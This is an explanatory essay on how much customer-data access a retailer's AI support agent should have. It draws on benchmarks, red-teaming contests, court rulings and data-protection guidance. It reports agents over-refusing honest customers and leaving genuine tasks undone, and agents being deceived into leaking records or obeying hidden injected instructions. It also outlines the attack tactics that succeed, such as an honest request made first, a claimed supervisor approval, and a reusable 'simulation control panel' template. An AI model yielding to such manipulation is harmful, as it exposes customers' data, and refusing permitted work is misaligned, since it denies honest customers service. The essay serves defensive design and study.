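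The Coinbase breach is a good argument against relying on human honesty, but it does little to support giving an AI agent the same access as staff. The bribed workers could take so much data because their jobs gave them broad access. An AI agent in the same role could not be bribed, but it would still have access to all that data. The company would probably also keep some human representatives for difficult cases, and criminals could still bribe them.

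### Why staff roles are broad

The "same job, same data" argument depends on a representative's access matching what the job requires, but that access partly reflects what is practical when a person does the job. A representative doesn't know who will call next, so the company grants access once, through a broad role. To restrict representatives to one customer at a time, somebody would have to open the right record at the start of each contact and close it at the end. If a supervisor spent 30 seconds approving each of the retailer's 10,000 daily contacts, the approvals would take about 83 hours of work a day, and customers would have to wait for them.

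Software can limit access much more precisely at almost no cost. The retailer's chat system already identifies the signed-in customer, so it can give the AI agent access to that customer's record when the chat opens and end that access when the chat closes. Some products already support parts of this. In Amazon Connect, a company can override the inputs that a model gives to a tool, according to AWS. The retailer could use this to replace whatever customer number the model proposes with the one from the login.

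Least privilege can therefore call for different access even when the task, the data and the risk are the same. Narrowing access is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents in each contact is greater than the cost of granting the access that is needed. For example, if narrowing prevents an expected loss of 5 cents per contact, the retailer would lose money by making its representatives get a 30-second approval from a supervisor who earns $30 an hour, because each approval takes 25 cents' worth of the supervisor's time. If the AI agent's access can be granted automatically for a tenth of a cent, restricting the agent is worthwhile. The argument for restricting it is stronger if the agent is also easier to deceive than a person, because narrower access then prevents a larger expected loss.

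The same software could restrict representatives too. When a signed-in customer asks for a person, the system could open that customer's record on the representative's screen and lock the rest. After the Coinbase breach, companies have good reason to consider this. Staff and AI agents would then have equal access again, but much less than most representatives have now.

It would work less well on the phone. A caller may not remember which email address they used, and the representative may have to search for the account before confirming who is calling. Representatives also handle cases the AI agent couldn't finish, such as a disputed identity or an order attached to the wrong person. When a company divides the work this way, the agent and the representative don't have quite the same job, and the agent doesn't need the access that only the representative's cases require.

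## Can an AI agent supply the judgement that staff access relies on?

The retailer relies on its representatives' judgement to ensure that they access only the right record. That judgement acts as a second, narrower set of permissions that changes with every call.

Suppose a woman phones, says she is a customer's wife and asks where his parcel is going. The order system's permission settings let the representative see the address, but don't determine how to respond. The representative has to decide whether she is who she claims to be, whether a wife is entitled to know, and how much to say. A good one might offer to send an update to the email address on the account.

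An AI agent with staff-level access would have to make the same decisions that staff do. Researchers have used benchmarks (sets of simulated tasks with automatic scoring) and red-teaming (attacks by people or programs to find a system's weaknesses) to test whether it can. They have found that AI agents have a good deal of judgement, but that a persistent liar can often get around it.

### False identities and protected records

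*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, September 2026) is the test closest to the phone call above. It tested 14 models from five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 35 tasks. Each task gave the AI agent a security policy, a set of tools, and records that its actions could change.

In the customer-support scenario, the agent could look up accounts, issue refunds and change email addresses. In one task, a supposed VIP demanded an urgent refund without an identity check. In another, a caller claimed that a manager had authorised a change of email address. In the third, a control, a genuine customer verified their identity and asked for a refund.

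The researchers ran the tasks once with the agent working alone and once with a live customer, played by another language model. In the support scenario, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time without the live customer and 16.9% of the time with one. In a related scenario, the agent had a case file that mixed shareable details with protected ones, such as a passport number, and people pressed for the whole file by citing a regulator, a supervisor's approval or a legal threat. The success rate in that scenario was 5.6% without the live customer and 24.9% with one.

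Customer service always involves a live customer, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. Persuasion alone may not explain them, because the live version also had longer conversations and more chances for the records to change.

The 16.9% may understate how often the lies worked, because the average includes the task with a genuine customer. If the agents always handled that customer correctly and each task had the same number of runs, the lies worked in about 25% of the runs of the two deceptive tasks.

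But failure rates also varied widely between models. Across all eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 8.6% of the time with a live user and GPT-5 failed 64.7%. The GPT-5 models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which probably raised their failure rates. In a further set of runs without the GPT-5 family, agents failed the support scenario only 5.4% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect than of how often a current agent would make it.

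Older results were much worse. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce's research group, tested whether AI agents would correctly refuse requests for other customers' personal details, internal business figures and confidential company knowledge. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never refused. Telling them to protect confidential information helped, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks.

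Those scores are now out of date. In the protected-file scenario of DUMA-Bench, agents kept to the policy in about three-quarters of runs with a live user. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Aleksandrov and colleagues gave their agents an explicit policy, while Huang and colleagues measured what models would do without one. A company should tell its agent the rules, but a new human employee would know without being told that other customers' phone numbers are private.

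An agent's discretion can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four models the same personal records and the same privacy policy, and changed only a sentence describing who would receive the answer. When the recipient was a human user, 83.3% of plain-text answers leaked protected data. When it was another AI agent, 94.8% did. (Both rates are high because the researchers wrote the requests to extract data. With ordinary requests, the leak rate was 12%.)

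In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human software engineer had a similar effect, so the technical-sounding setting may be the cause more than the recipient being an AI. The effect disappeared when the models had to answer in a structured data format, and a follow-up with Llama 3.3 found no significant difference. All four models are old. Still, a retailer whose customers use AI assistants to chase refunds would want to know whether its agent treats those assistants more generously than it treats people.

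### Customers who keep arguing

A fraudster who is refused usually tries another story. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues describe an automated attacker they built at IBM. It poses as a customer and tries to manipulate a service agent into breaking its refund and cancellation rules. It worked better than standard tricks such as emotional manipulation, and the simple defences they tried gave only partial protection. However, the attacker could plan its approach using the company's policy, which few real fraudsters have read.

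*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. Its simulated customer knows neither the policy nor the tools, and has to find the weak points by talking. The benchmark simulates a retailer, with 33 tools and 17 kinds of scenario. In one, a customer returning a gift wants the refund sent as a new gift card to an unapproved email address. The customer starts with a harmless reason and tries another approach after each refusal, such as citing an out-of-date record or a supervisor's earlier approval, or asking for a manager. Other scenarios involve redirecting a password-reset link, changing a recovery phone number or obtaining somebody's pharmacy purchases. The agent's policy explicitly forbids all of these outcomes.

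The table shows how often six models failed. In the first column, the attacker had a goal but no plan for persuading the agent. In the second, it had a story and a series of tactics. In the third, it first made an honest, unrelated request in the same chat.

| Model | No plan | Planned persuasion | Planned persuasion after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
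| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

The last column is the most worrying for customer service, because making an honest request first takes the attacker almost no effort. It raised the average failure rate from 39% to 56%. A longer conversation doesn't seem to explain the increase. With two of the models, the researchers stretched the attack over more messages without the honest request, and the agents failed about 40% of the time, compared with 57% when the honest request was included. The agents hadn't simply lost track of the rules either, since with another pair of models, sending the full policy again just before the attack changed the failure rate by only about one percentage point. Apparently, the honest request led the agents to treat the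 customer as trustworthy.

These rates overstate how often an agent did something forbidden, because they also count agents that resisted the attack but then failed to complete a permitted alternative. In many scenarios, the customer eventually gives up and accepts such an alternative, for example a refund to a gift card already on the account. Most of the scenarios are about money or account recovery, often on the attacker's own account, so they test an agent's general firmness more than its care with other people's records.

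The test retailer's password-reset tool shows how much a broad role leaves to the agent's judgement. The tool checks that the account exists, then sends the link to whatever address the agent supplies. Its description includes an instruction to use only a verified address, but the code doesn't enforce this, so an attacker who deceives the agent gets the link. With a line of code comparing the address with those on the account, this check would no longer depend on the agent's judgement.

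Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two defences along these lines. One used ordinary code to check each proposed change against the policy and the database, which cut the average failure rate from 39% to about 31%. The other used a second language model to read the conversation and approve or block the change, which cut the rate to about 30%. The code can't catch violations that show up only in the conversation, and blocking a change doesn't guarantee that the agent will then finish the permitted task.

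### Honest customers who get refused

An agent could avoid every attack by refusing everybody. Hashemi Rad and colleagues matched each attack with at least one similar request from an honest customer, so their scores also partly measure how much caution hurts honest customers. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly handled about 93% of the honest requests matched to attacks it refused. The figure stayed at 93% with the code-based checks. Having the second model check Claude's work stopped slightly more attacks but lowered the figure to about 85%.

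The trade-off is much starker in a test of personal assistants, which face a different problem. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI agents would enter their users' passwords and personal details on fake websites. When the user asked the agent to sign in to a particular site, Claude Opus 4.8 gave information to the fake site in 31.2% of cases and failed to complete 6.6% of genuine sign-ins. When the user only asked it to sort an inbox, it leaked information in 1.8% of cases but left 88.3% of the genuine tasks undone. Some of that inaction was reasonable, since the user hadn't asked it to sign in anywhere. But it leaked less mostly because it was less willing to act at all, and it wasn't much better at telling genuine requests from fake ones.

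Giving the agent a fact to check worked better than making it more suspicious. When the researchers supplied the official web address and told the agent to compare it with the one it saw, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate on genuine tasks rose by 23 percentage points. A verified login could give a customer-service agent a similar fact to check.

Even a low rate of false refusals affects many people, because most customers are honest. If 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily chats are deceptive, and its AI agent refuses 99% of the liars and 2% of everybody else, it will turn away 99 liars and 198 honest customers. Two-thirds of the people it refuses will be telling the truth. Human representatives have the same problem. Both can be less suspicious when a successful lie would do less damage.

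### No comparison with staff

None of these studies appears to have tested human representatives on the same conversations, so they don't measure whether AI agents have better or worse judgement than the staff they work beside. TACT-Bench instead used people to check the automatic scoring and some of the scenarios, and CRMArena-Pro had experienced professionals judge whether the simulated company was realistic.

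Cases of deceived or bribed staff don't show what share of attempts succeed, because they leave out failed attempts. If ten callers fooled a help desk last year, its staff might have been careless, or they might have turned away ten thousand others who tried.

A company could run the comparison itself by giving representatives and an AI agent the same policy and tools, then sending both a mixture of honest and deceptive customers without saying which was which. The test should take place during the representatives' ordinary work and without their knowledge, since people who know they are in a security test will be unusually careful. The AI agent might well do better, because it doesn't get tired at the end of a shift and can reread the whole policy before every reply.

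A representative also has a job to lose, which may deter a dishonest one but doesn't help an honest one to recognise a lie.

### Hundreds of cheap attempts

Even if such a test showed that representatives and the AI agent each wrongly disclosed a record in 1% of deceptive contacts, the AI agent would still be riskier.

If every try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

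1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Making 300 ten-minute phone calls to human staff would take 50 hours, and the staff would probably start telling each other about the strange caller. A program could open 300 chats with the AI agent at once.

Attack success rates of around 1% are common in public contests where large numbers of people compete to break AI models. The security company Gray Swan ran the most recent large contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, shortly after relaunching its contests with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which broke a model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4%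 against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, 300 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success.

The contest wasn't about customer service, and it counted each message as an attempt, so the retailer can't use these rates for its own agent. There may not be a single failure rate, because the result depends heavily on who is attacking and what they want. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time in an earlier contest, 4.7% in a benchmark of unusually strong attacks and 16.4% in DUMA-Bench with a live user.

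The 95% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in the benchmark of strong attacks, attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

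The same thing happened in the support scenario of DUMA-Bench. In the runs without the GPT-5 models, agents failed 5.4% of the time. If those failures were independent, five runs would include at least one about 24% of the time, but the actual figure was 13%.

The gap arises because an average can combine easy targets with very hard ones. In the extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that attacks always work on one target in 100 and never on the rest. An attacker who picked a target at random and tried it 300 times would still have only a 1% chance of success. Any variation in difficulty between targets brings the chance below 95%.

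Repeated attempts may also be less varied than they look. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools that produced thousands of successful attacks on a small model. Many of these seem to have been the same few tricks reworded. One tool met its own test for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. If a model is immune to a trick, trying 300 rewordings of it may work little better than trying one.

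However, an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the story can make the hundredth try much better than the first. The true figure could therefore be higher than 95% for a determined attacker, though it could be far lower for a clumsy program that repeats itself. The calculation is most useful as a warning that a 1% failure rate, which sounds excellent for a single conversation, gives little protection against somebody who can have hundreds.

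Rate limits lower the attacker's chance of success by making *n* smaller. If the retailer blocks an account for the rest of the day after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 4.9% chance of success each day under the same assumptions. Making 300 tries would take 60 days, which gives the retailer time to notice. But an attacker with 100 accounts can make 500 tries in a day, which brings the chance back above 99%.

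The retailer could make new accounts harder to open, or count suspicious requests for each customer's record no matter which account they come from. Counting requests this way protects a customer well against a thief who wants that customer's record in particular, but it does less against one who will take anybody's record and never asks for the same one twice. Human staff limit the rate of requests because each can take only one call at a time and callers have to queue.

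### One flaw in every conversation

The retailer's representatives have different weaknesses. One is too kind to people who cry, another is easily impressed by titles, and a caller doesn't know who will pick up. The AI agent has the same weaknesses in every chat, so a trick that works in one chat can work in another.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well tricks carry over. It analyses the earlier contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

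The researchers then reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. At least half of the attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on that model again. Reusing a successful attack is therefore easier than finding one.

This makes a large difference to how many records a thief can get. Suppose human representatives fall for 1% of lies, independently of one another. A thief who makes 300 calls can expect to get three records. Now suppose the AI agent also falls for 1% of new tricks, but a trick that has worked once then works half the time. The thief needs about 100 tries to find a trick that works and can use it in the remaining 200 to get about 100 more records, which is more than 30 times as many as the representatives would give away.

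Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which persuades the agent that it is inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes similar results from an earlier contest with more than 2 million chats, in which 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model. A fraudster may therefore be able to use a trick that somebody else developed on another company's agent against the retailer's, and skip the first 100 tries.

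Sharing one model also helps the retailer defend itself. When the retailer discovers a trick, it can correct the agent's instructions or block a tool, and every chat has the fix within minutes. Retraining hundreds of representatives takes weeks, and some will forget what they were taught.

But training a model to resist one trick doesn't necessarily protect it against others. In the study Zorz describes, researchers retrained a small model on the successful attacks from each of the two tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks did worse against new ones than the version trained on 4,282. At its worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The researchers think the larger collection mostly contained more copies of the same few tricks.

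They had more success when they rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their attacks about 250 times then broke at most four of the same 40 tasks, and one of the retrained models completed slightly more of its ordinary work than before. Training can evidently improve an agent's judgement without reducing the ordinary work it completes. But in a live service, anyone who learned one of the remaining successful attacks could use it until the company found out.

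## Who is held responsible when customer data is misused?

When a support service gives a customer's data to the wrong person, the purpose of holding somebody accountable is to compensate the customer, deter people from doing the same thing, and establish what happened so that the company can fix it. A representative can lose a job or face prosecution, and an AI agent can't. That difference matters much more for deterrence than for compensation, and its effect on investigations depends mostly on what the company records, so it is a weaker reason to give the agent less access than it seems.

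### Who pays the customer

A customer harmed by a leak will usually seek compensation from the company, because a representative on an ordinary wage couldn't pay a large claim. English law often makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong, which is called vicarious liability. The UK Supreme Court decided *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020) on the limits of that rule.

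In 2013 the supermarket chain Morrisons asked Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, to send its payroll data to outside auditors. Skelton, who resented an earlier disciplinary warning, kept a copy and later put it online. The copy contained the data of 99,998 employees, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB (2020), and more than 5,500 of them sued. Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

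The court asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised work that it could fairly count as part of the job. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, not to publish it. The job gave Skelton the opportunity to leak the data, but that wasn't enough to make Morrisons liable, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the employer's business.

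The judgment gives employers only limited protection. The trial judge had found that Morrisons wasn't at fault itself, but a company with poor security could still be directly liable. The Supreme Court also rejected Morrisons' argument that data-protection law rules out vicarious liability. If a caller deceives one of the imaginary retailer's representatives into reading out another customer's address, the representative is still trying to do the job, so the retailer would probably have to pay. It would have a better defence if the representative had sold the address, as the bribed workers did at Coinbase. Even then, the customer could argue that the retailer was careless to let every representative open all 500,000 records.

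The best-known ruling on AI agents is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Under the policy on the page the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

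Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

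The small-claims decision against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on a finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, was stricter in May 2026. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a chatbot run by the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify falsely told people that the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The company's website had never described them that way. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares to Air Canada's argument. It also held that a company is responsible for its chatbot's false statements even if it trained the chatbot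 only on accurate data, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case was about an injunction under unfair-competition law, not damages, and the ruling was not yet final when the law firm CMS summarised it in June.

Two other German courts have held companies responsible for what their AI systems publish. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling about a false claim by the Grok chatbot on X that an association received government funding. A Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the linked sources themselves, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

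All four rulings are about false statements. No published ruling appears to have decided who pays when a customer-service AI agent discloses another customer's data. Still, a court would have little reason to let the company blame its software, because the software has no money and nobody can sue it. If the court did, the customer whose data was disclosed would have to find the attacker to seek compensation.

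A company may bear more of the liability for its AI agent than for a rogue employee. In *Morrison*, a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked payroll data because of a personal grudge. A company can't use that defence for an AI agent, which has no personal motives. But comparing *Morrison* with *Moffatt* exaggerates the difference between liability for AI agents and for employees, because *Morrison* involved a deliberate leak and *Moffatt* involved a chatbot that negligently gave a customer wrong information. An AI agent that is tricked into misusing customer data is most like a human representative who is tricked, and the company would probably be liable for either one's mistake.

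EU law narrows the difference between human staff and AI agents further. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people claim compensation from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. If the controller has broken the regulation, it can avoid paying only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. In 2024, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't prove this merely by blaming somebody who works under its authority. A European retailer could find it difficult to avoid liability whether an employee or an AI agent misused the data.

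The retailer may have bought its AI agent from a software company. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, classes such a supplier as a "processor", which handles data for the controller, in this case the retailer. The retailer remains responsible for complying with the law, though it may recover some of its losses from the supplier if the contract allows. It also has to tell people about a serious breach, as Meta did in its breach notices after the Instagram account hijackings.

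### Who has something to lose

Representatives who misuse customer data can lose their jobs and face prosecution. In the UK, section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent, according to Local Government Lawyer. Having a login isn't a defence if the company never agreed to the login being used that way.

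The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes a typical prosecution in *Former RAC employee fined for stealing data of victims of road traffic incidents* (2023). A customer-service worker at the RAC, a breakdown-assistance company, photographed accident records on a computer screen. In one month, 21 drivers complained to the RAC that claims companies had phoned them soon after their accidents. Investigators later found photographs relating to more than 100 accidents on the worker's phones. The worker pleaded guilty to two offences and was fined £5,000.

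Other fines have been much smaller. Enterprise Rent-A-Car dismissed a manager for gross misconduct over at least 213 customer records, and a court fined the manager £265 plus costs, according to the ICO's *Car rental manager fined after unlawfully obtaining customer data* (2024). The ICO's *Qonain Hussain* (2025) reports a £1,500 fine for an insurance claims worker who had opened 1,550 customer records.

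Prosecution is also rare. The ICO's criminal team investigated 92 cases involving section 170 between June 2018 and June 2023, about 18 a year for the whole country. Dismissal is probably the greater deterrent. Suppose one of the retailer's representatives earns £2,000 a month and would need six months to find another job. Dismissal would cost £12,000, and a fine might add £1,500. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected cost of stealing data is

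0.1 × (£12,000 + £1,500) = £1,350,

of which the fine accounts for only £150. At the $200 a picture alleged in the lawsuit over the Coinbase breach, about ten pictures would cover it. The threat of punishment can stop a representative from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity, but a determined buyer can outbid it.

The threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter an AI agent, which has no wages or freedom to lose. A retailer can switch it off, but that prospect won't make it more careful in the next chat. However, personal deterrence mainly prevents deliberate theft, which isn't the main danger with an AI agent. The lack of deterrence matters more when fear of dismissal would have made a human representative check a suspicious caller more carefully.

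Some people can still be deterred. Section 170 should apply equally to a fraudster who tricks an AI agent into disclosing a customer's record and one who tricks a human representative, because both obtain personal data without the controller's consent. However, the police may never find a fraudster who attacked the agent from another country. Section 170 is less likely to apply to an employee who carelessly gave the agent an administrator's login, because the company had authorised that work. The company could discipline the employee, but the leak might come months later, after several other people had changed the system.

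Most of the remaining pressure falls on the company. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. There is a good economic argument for this, since liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The retailer, unlike a representative, can redesign the order system so that its AI agent can't open the other 499,999 records, which would protect them better than the threat of punishment.

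The argument depends on the company expecting to pay. C$812.02 won't persuade an airline to rebuild its software, and many victims of a small leak will never learn where a fraudster got their address. If the retailer saves £1 million a year by using an AI agent and expects its leaks to cost £50,000 in claims and fines, it could accept the leaks. Its customers would then bear the losses that nobody traced back to it. Dismissal is a weaker threat than a large fine, but it directly affects the person deciding whether to open the record.

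### Finding out who did it

The RAC case also shows how much investigators can learn from individual logins. The company reviewed who had opened the 21 drivers' records and found that only one employee had opened all of them.

Suppose the retailer has 200 representatives and each customer's record is opened by five of them, chosen at random. The chance that an innocent representative opened any particular record is 5/200, or 2.5%. After three complaints from different customers, the expected number of innocent representatives who opened all three records is

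200 × 0.025³ ≈ 0.003.

If three of a retailer's customers complain that their data was stolen, the access log would usually be enough to identify a thief among human staff, because few employees would have opened all three records. But if one AI agent answers every chat, it may have opened all three for good reasons, so its name in the log is almost no help in identifying the thief. The retailer needs to know which chat led to each look-up, and which verified customer was in that chat.

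Access times also help identify human staff who steal data. In the insurance case, the worker opened many of the 1,550 records outside scheduled hours or during annual leave. An AI agent works all day and never takes leave, so investigators can't use its access times to detect misuse.

The company may not know whether a person or a program opened the record. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents couldn't clearly distinguish between the two. If the retailer's AI agent works under representatives' logins, an innocent representative might have to explain what the agent did. The AEPD also warns that large numbers of AI agents and automated services create many technical accounts, which are hard to monitor and revoke.

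An AI agent can be easier to investigate than a person if the retailer keeps good records. The retailer can store every message the agent received, every tool call and every result. It has no comparable record of what made a representative open a file, and the representative may lie about it. The agent's log could show that it looked up another customer's order immediately after reading a line hidden in a delivery note. If the log also records who wrote the note, investigators can trace the lookup to somebody who never took part in the chat.

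What the model read doesn't always explain why it acted as it did. The AEPD notes that the same input can produce different sequences of actions over time, so running the chat again may not reproduce the leak. It recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for these records, because it can give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the cause.

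These records are another store of customer data that someone might steal. The AEPD advises companies to keep only what they need for tracing and security, replace names with codes where possible, and set dates for deletion. It also suggests storing the content of requests separately for each service and keeping it out of the logs of shared components, such as a language model that several services use. The retailer could then investigate a refund chat without creating a single archive of all its customers' messages.

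### What data-protection law requires

A company has legal duties about access to customer data even if nobody misuses it. Four articles of the GDPR matter most here, and the UK has kept its own version with the same numbering.

- Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This is the principle of data minimisation.
- Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems, taking account of the available technology, its cost and the risks to people. By default, a system should use only the data each purpose needs, and this limit covers who can access the data as well as how much the company collects.
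- Article 29 allows processors, and people working under a controller or processor, to use the data only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.
- Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. Companies must also take steps to ensure that people with access follow the controller's instructions.

Articles 29 and 32 apply more clearly to human representatives than to AI agents. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't itself break Article 29, although an outside supplier that runs it can. But an AI agent that follows instructions hidden in an order note is using customer data at a stranger's direction, which these articles are meant to prevent. The retailer's general duty under Article 32 to keep its data secure covers the agent, as it does the retailer's other software.

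Regulators began publishing detailed advice on AI agents in early 2026. The AEPD's guidance offers some support for equal access. In its example, an office assistant arranges an employee's travel, and the basic legal analysis is the same if the company uses an AI agent or an outside travel agency instead. If an AI agent replaces an administrator and uses the same connections to the same services, the AEPD considers it the same data processing. The retailer therefore wouldn't automatically need a new legal justification for letting an AI agent answer questions about orders.

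But the same analysis can lead to different access limits for AI agents and human representatives, because cost is a factor under Article 25 and limiting access to one record at a time costs far less for an AI agent. The AEPD encourages companies that adopt AI agents to add protections that were impossible in manual work. It also recommends least privilege and a "need to know" policy, and warns that attackers can use an agent with excessive permissions to reach other systems.

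In another of its examples, similar to the retailer's problem, a company wants to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which would expose everyone else's data, or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD makes the same point whether a human or an AI agent does the checking. For the retailer, a tool that reports whether a customer's refund has gone out is better than one that returns a page of orders for the model to search.

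The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report published in January 2026, states that AI agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. Companies need a justifiable reason to give an agent access to information and shouldn't do so "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO compares managing this access to applying least privilege.

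People the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at first. Some suggested widening its access gradually as it proves reliable, while others preferred to give it more information from the start because context helps it perform better. For a retailer, that context could include the current customer's earlier orders, but it is much harder to see how other customers' orders would help.

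The AEPD also describes a simple security test, the "Rule of 2", which other organisations developed. It lists three features of an AI agent:

1. It processes text that could come from an attacker.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can take actions automatically.

An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these. The retailer's agent would have all three if it read customers' messages, could open any record and could change a delivery address by itself. The AEPD gives an example of what companies shouldn't allow: an agent that answers emails automatically and has unrestricted access to sensitive information.

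Customer-level access reduces the danger from the second feature, because customers can already see their own orders. Some danger remains, because text from someone else could still make the agent misuse the current customer's data. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for analysis, so meeting it doesn't prove that a company has complied with the GDPR.

An AI agent can also reveal customer data from its memory, despite limits on its database access. Some agents store details of past cases to help with later ones. If the retailer's agent keeps everybody's cases in one shared memory, a customer might get it to reveal another person's complaint even if the agent never opens that person's record. A human representative also remembers past customers, but can't remember all 10,000 of a day's chats. The AEPD recommends separating memory by task, case or user.

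Neither regulator has settled these questions. The ICO says its report is not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In *Next steps*, the ICO promises a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will affect AI agents. The AEPD was the first EU authority to publish such detailed guidance on AI agents, as Pliauškaitė observed in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* in February. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, doesn't appear to have issued its own.

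The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some of its rules for specific industries limit access by role. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, health insurers and most healthcare providers must identify which members or groups of their workforce need patients' information and what kinds each needs. They must make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. An insurer might let its billing staff see what a treatment cost but not the doctor's notes.

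That duty covers people, but the accompanying Security Rule requires technical controls that allow access only to authorised "persons or software programs". An insurer therefore has to decide what its AI agent may see. The more general duty to use only the minimum necessary information applies to most of an insurer's work, whether a person or a program does it.

These rules neither require nor outright forbid giving AI agents and human staff the same access. A company could comply by giving both narrow access. If the retailer wants its AI agent to have the representatives' full access, it has to explain why a program that needs one record per chat should be able to open half a million. Pointing to the staff's access is a weak justification, because the legal test is what the task requires, for staff as well as for AI agents. The retailer can defend its representatives' broad access on grounds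 of cost, but that defence will weaken as software makes narrow access cheaper to provide for people too.

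## How does an agent with only the customer's own access work?

In September 2025, Oren Eini's *AI Agents Security* proposed treating an AI agent as an untrusted outsider, "even if it is something that you built", with the same access as the customer it is talking to. The agent sits outside the security perimeter, and the company's systems check its requests as strictly as the customer's own. If the agent can do its job with that access, a retailer doesn't have to justify giving it access to half a million records.

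Eini compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison. The prison lets the lawyer in without assuming that the lawyer is on its side. A retailer can likewise let an agent work with its order system without relying on the agent to behave well.

Under this proposal, the agent can read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, both of which the customer can already see on the website. The agent is still useful because it can read them in bulk. A customer who wants to know how much they spent on printer ink over three years would have to click through dozens of pages, while the agent can fetch every invoice from that period and add up the ink purchases.

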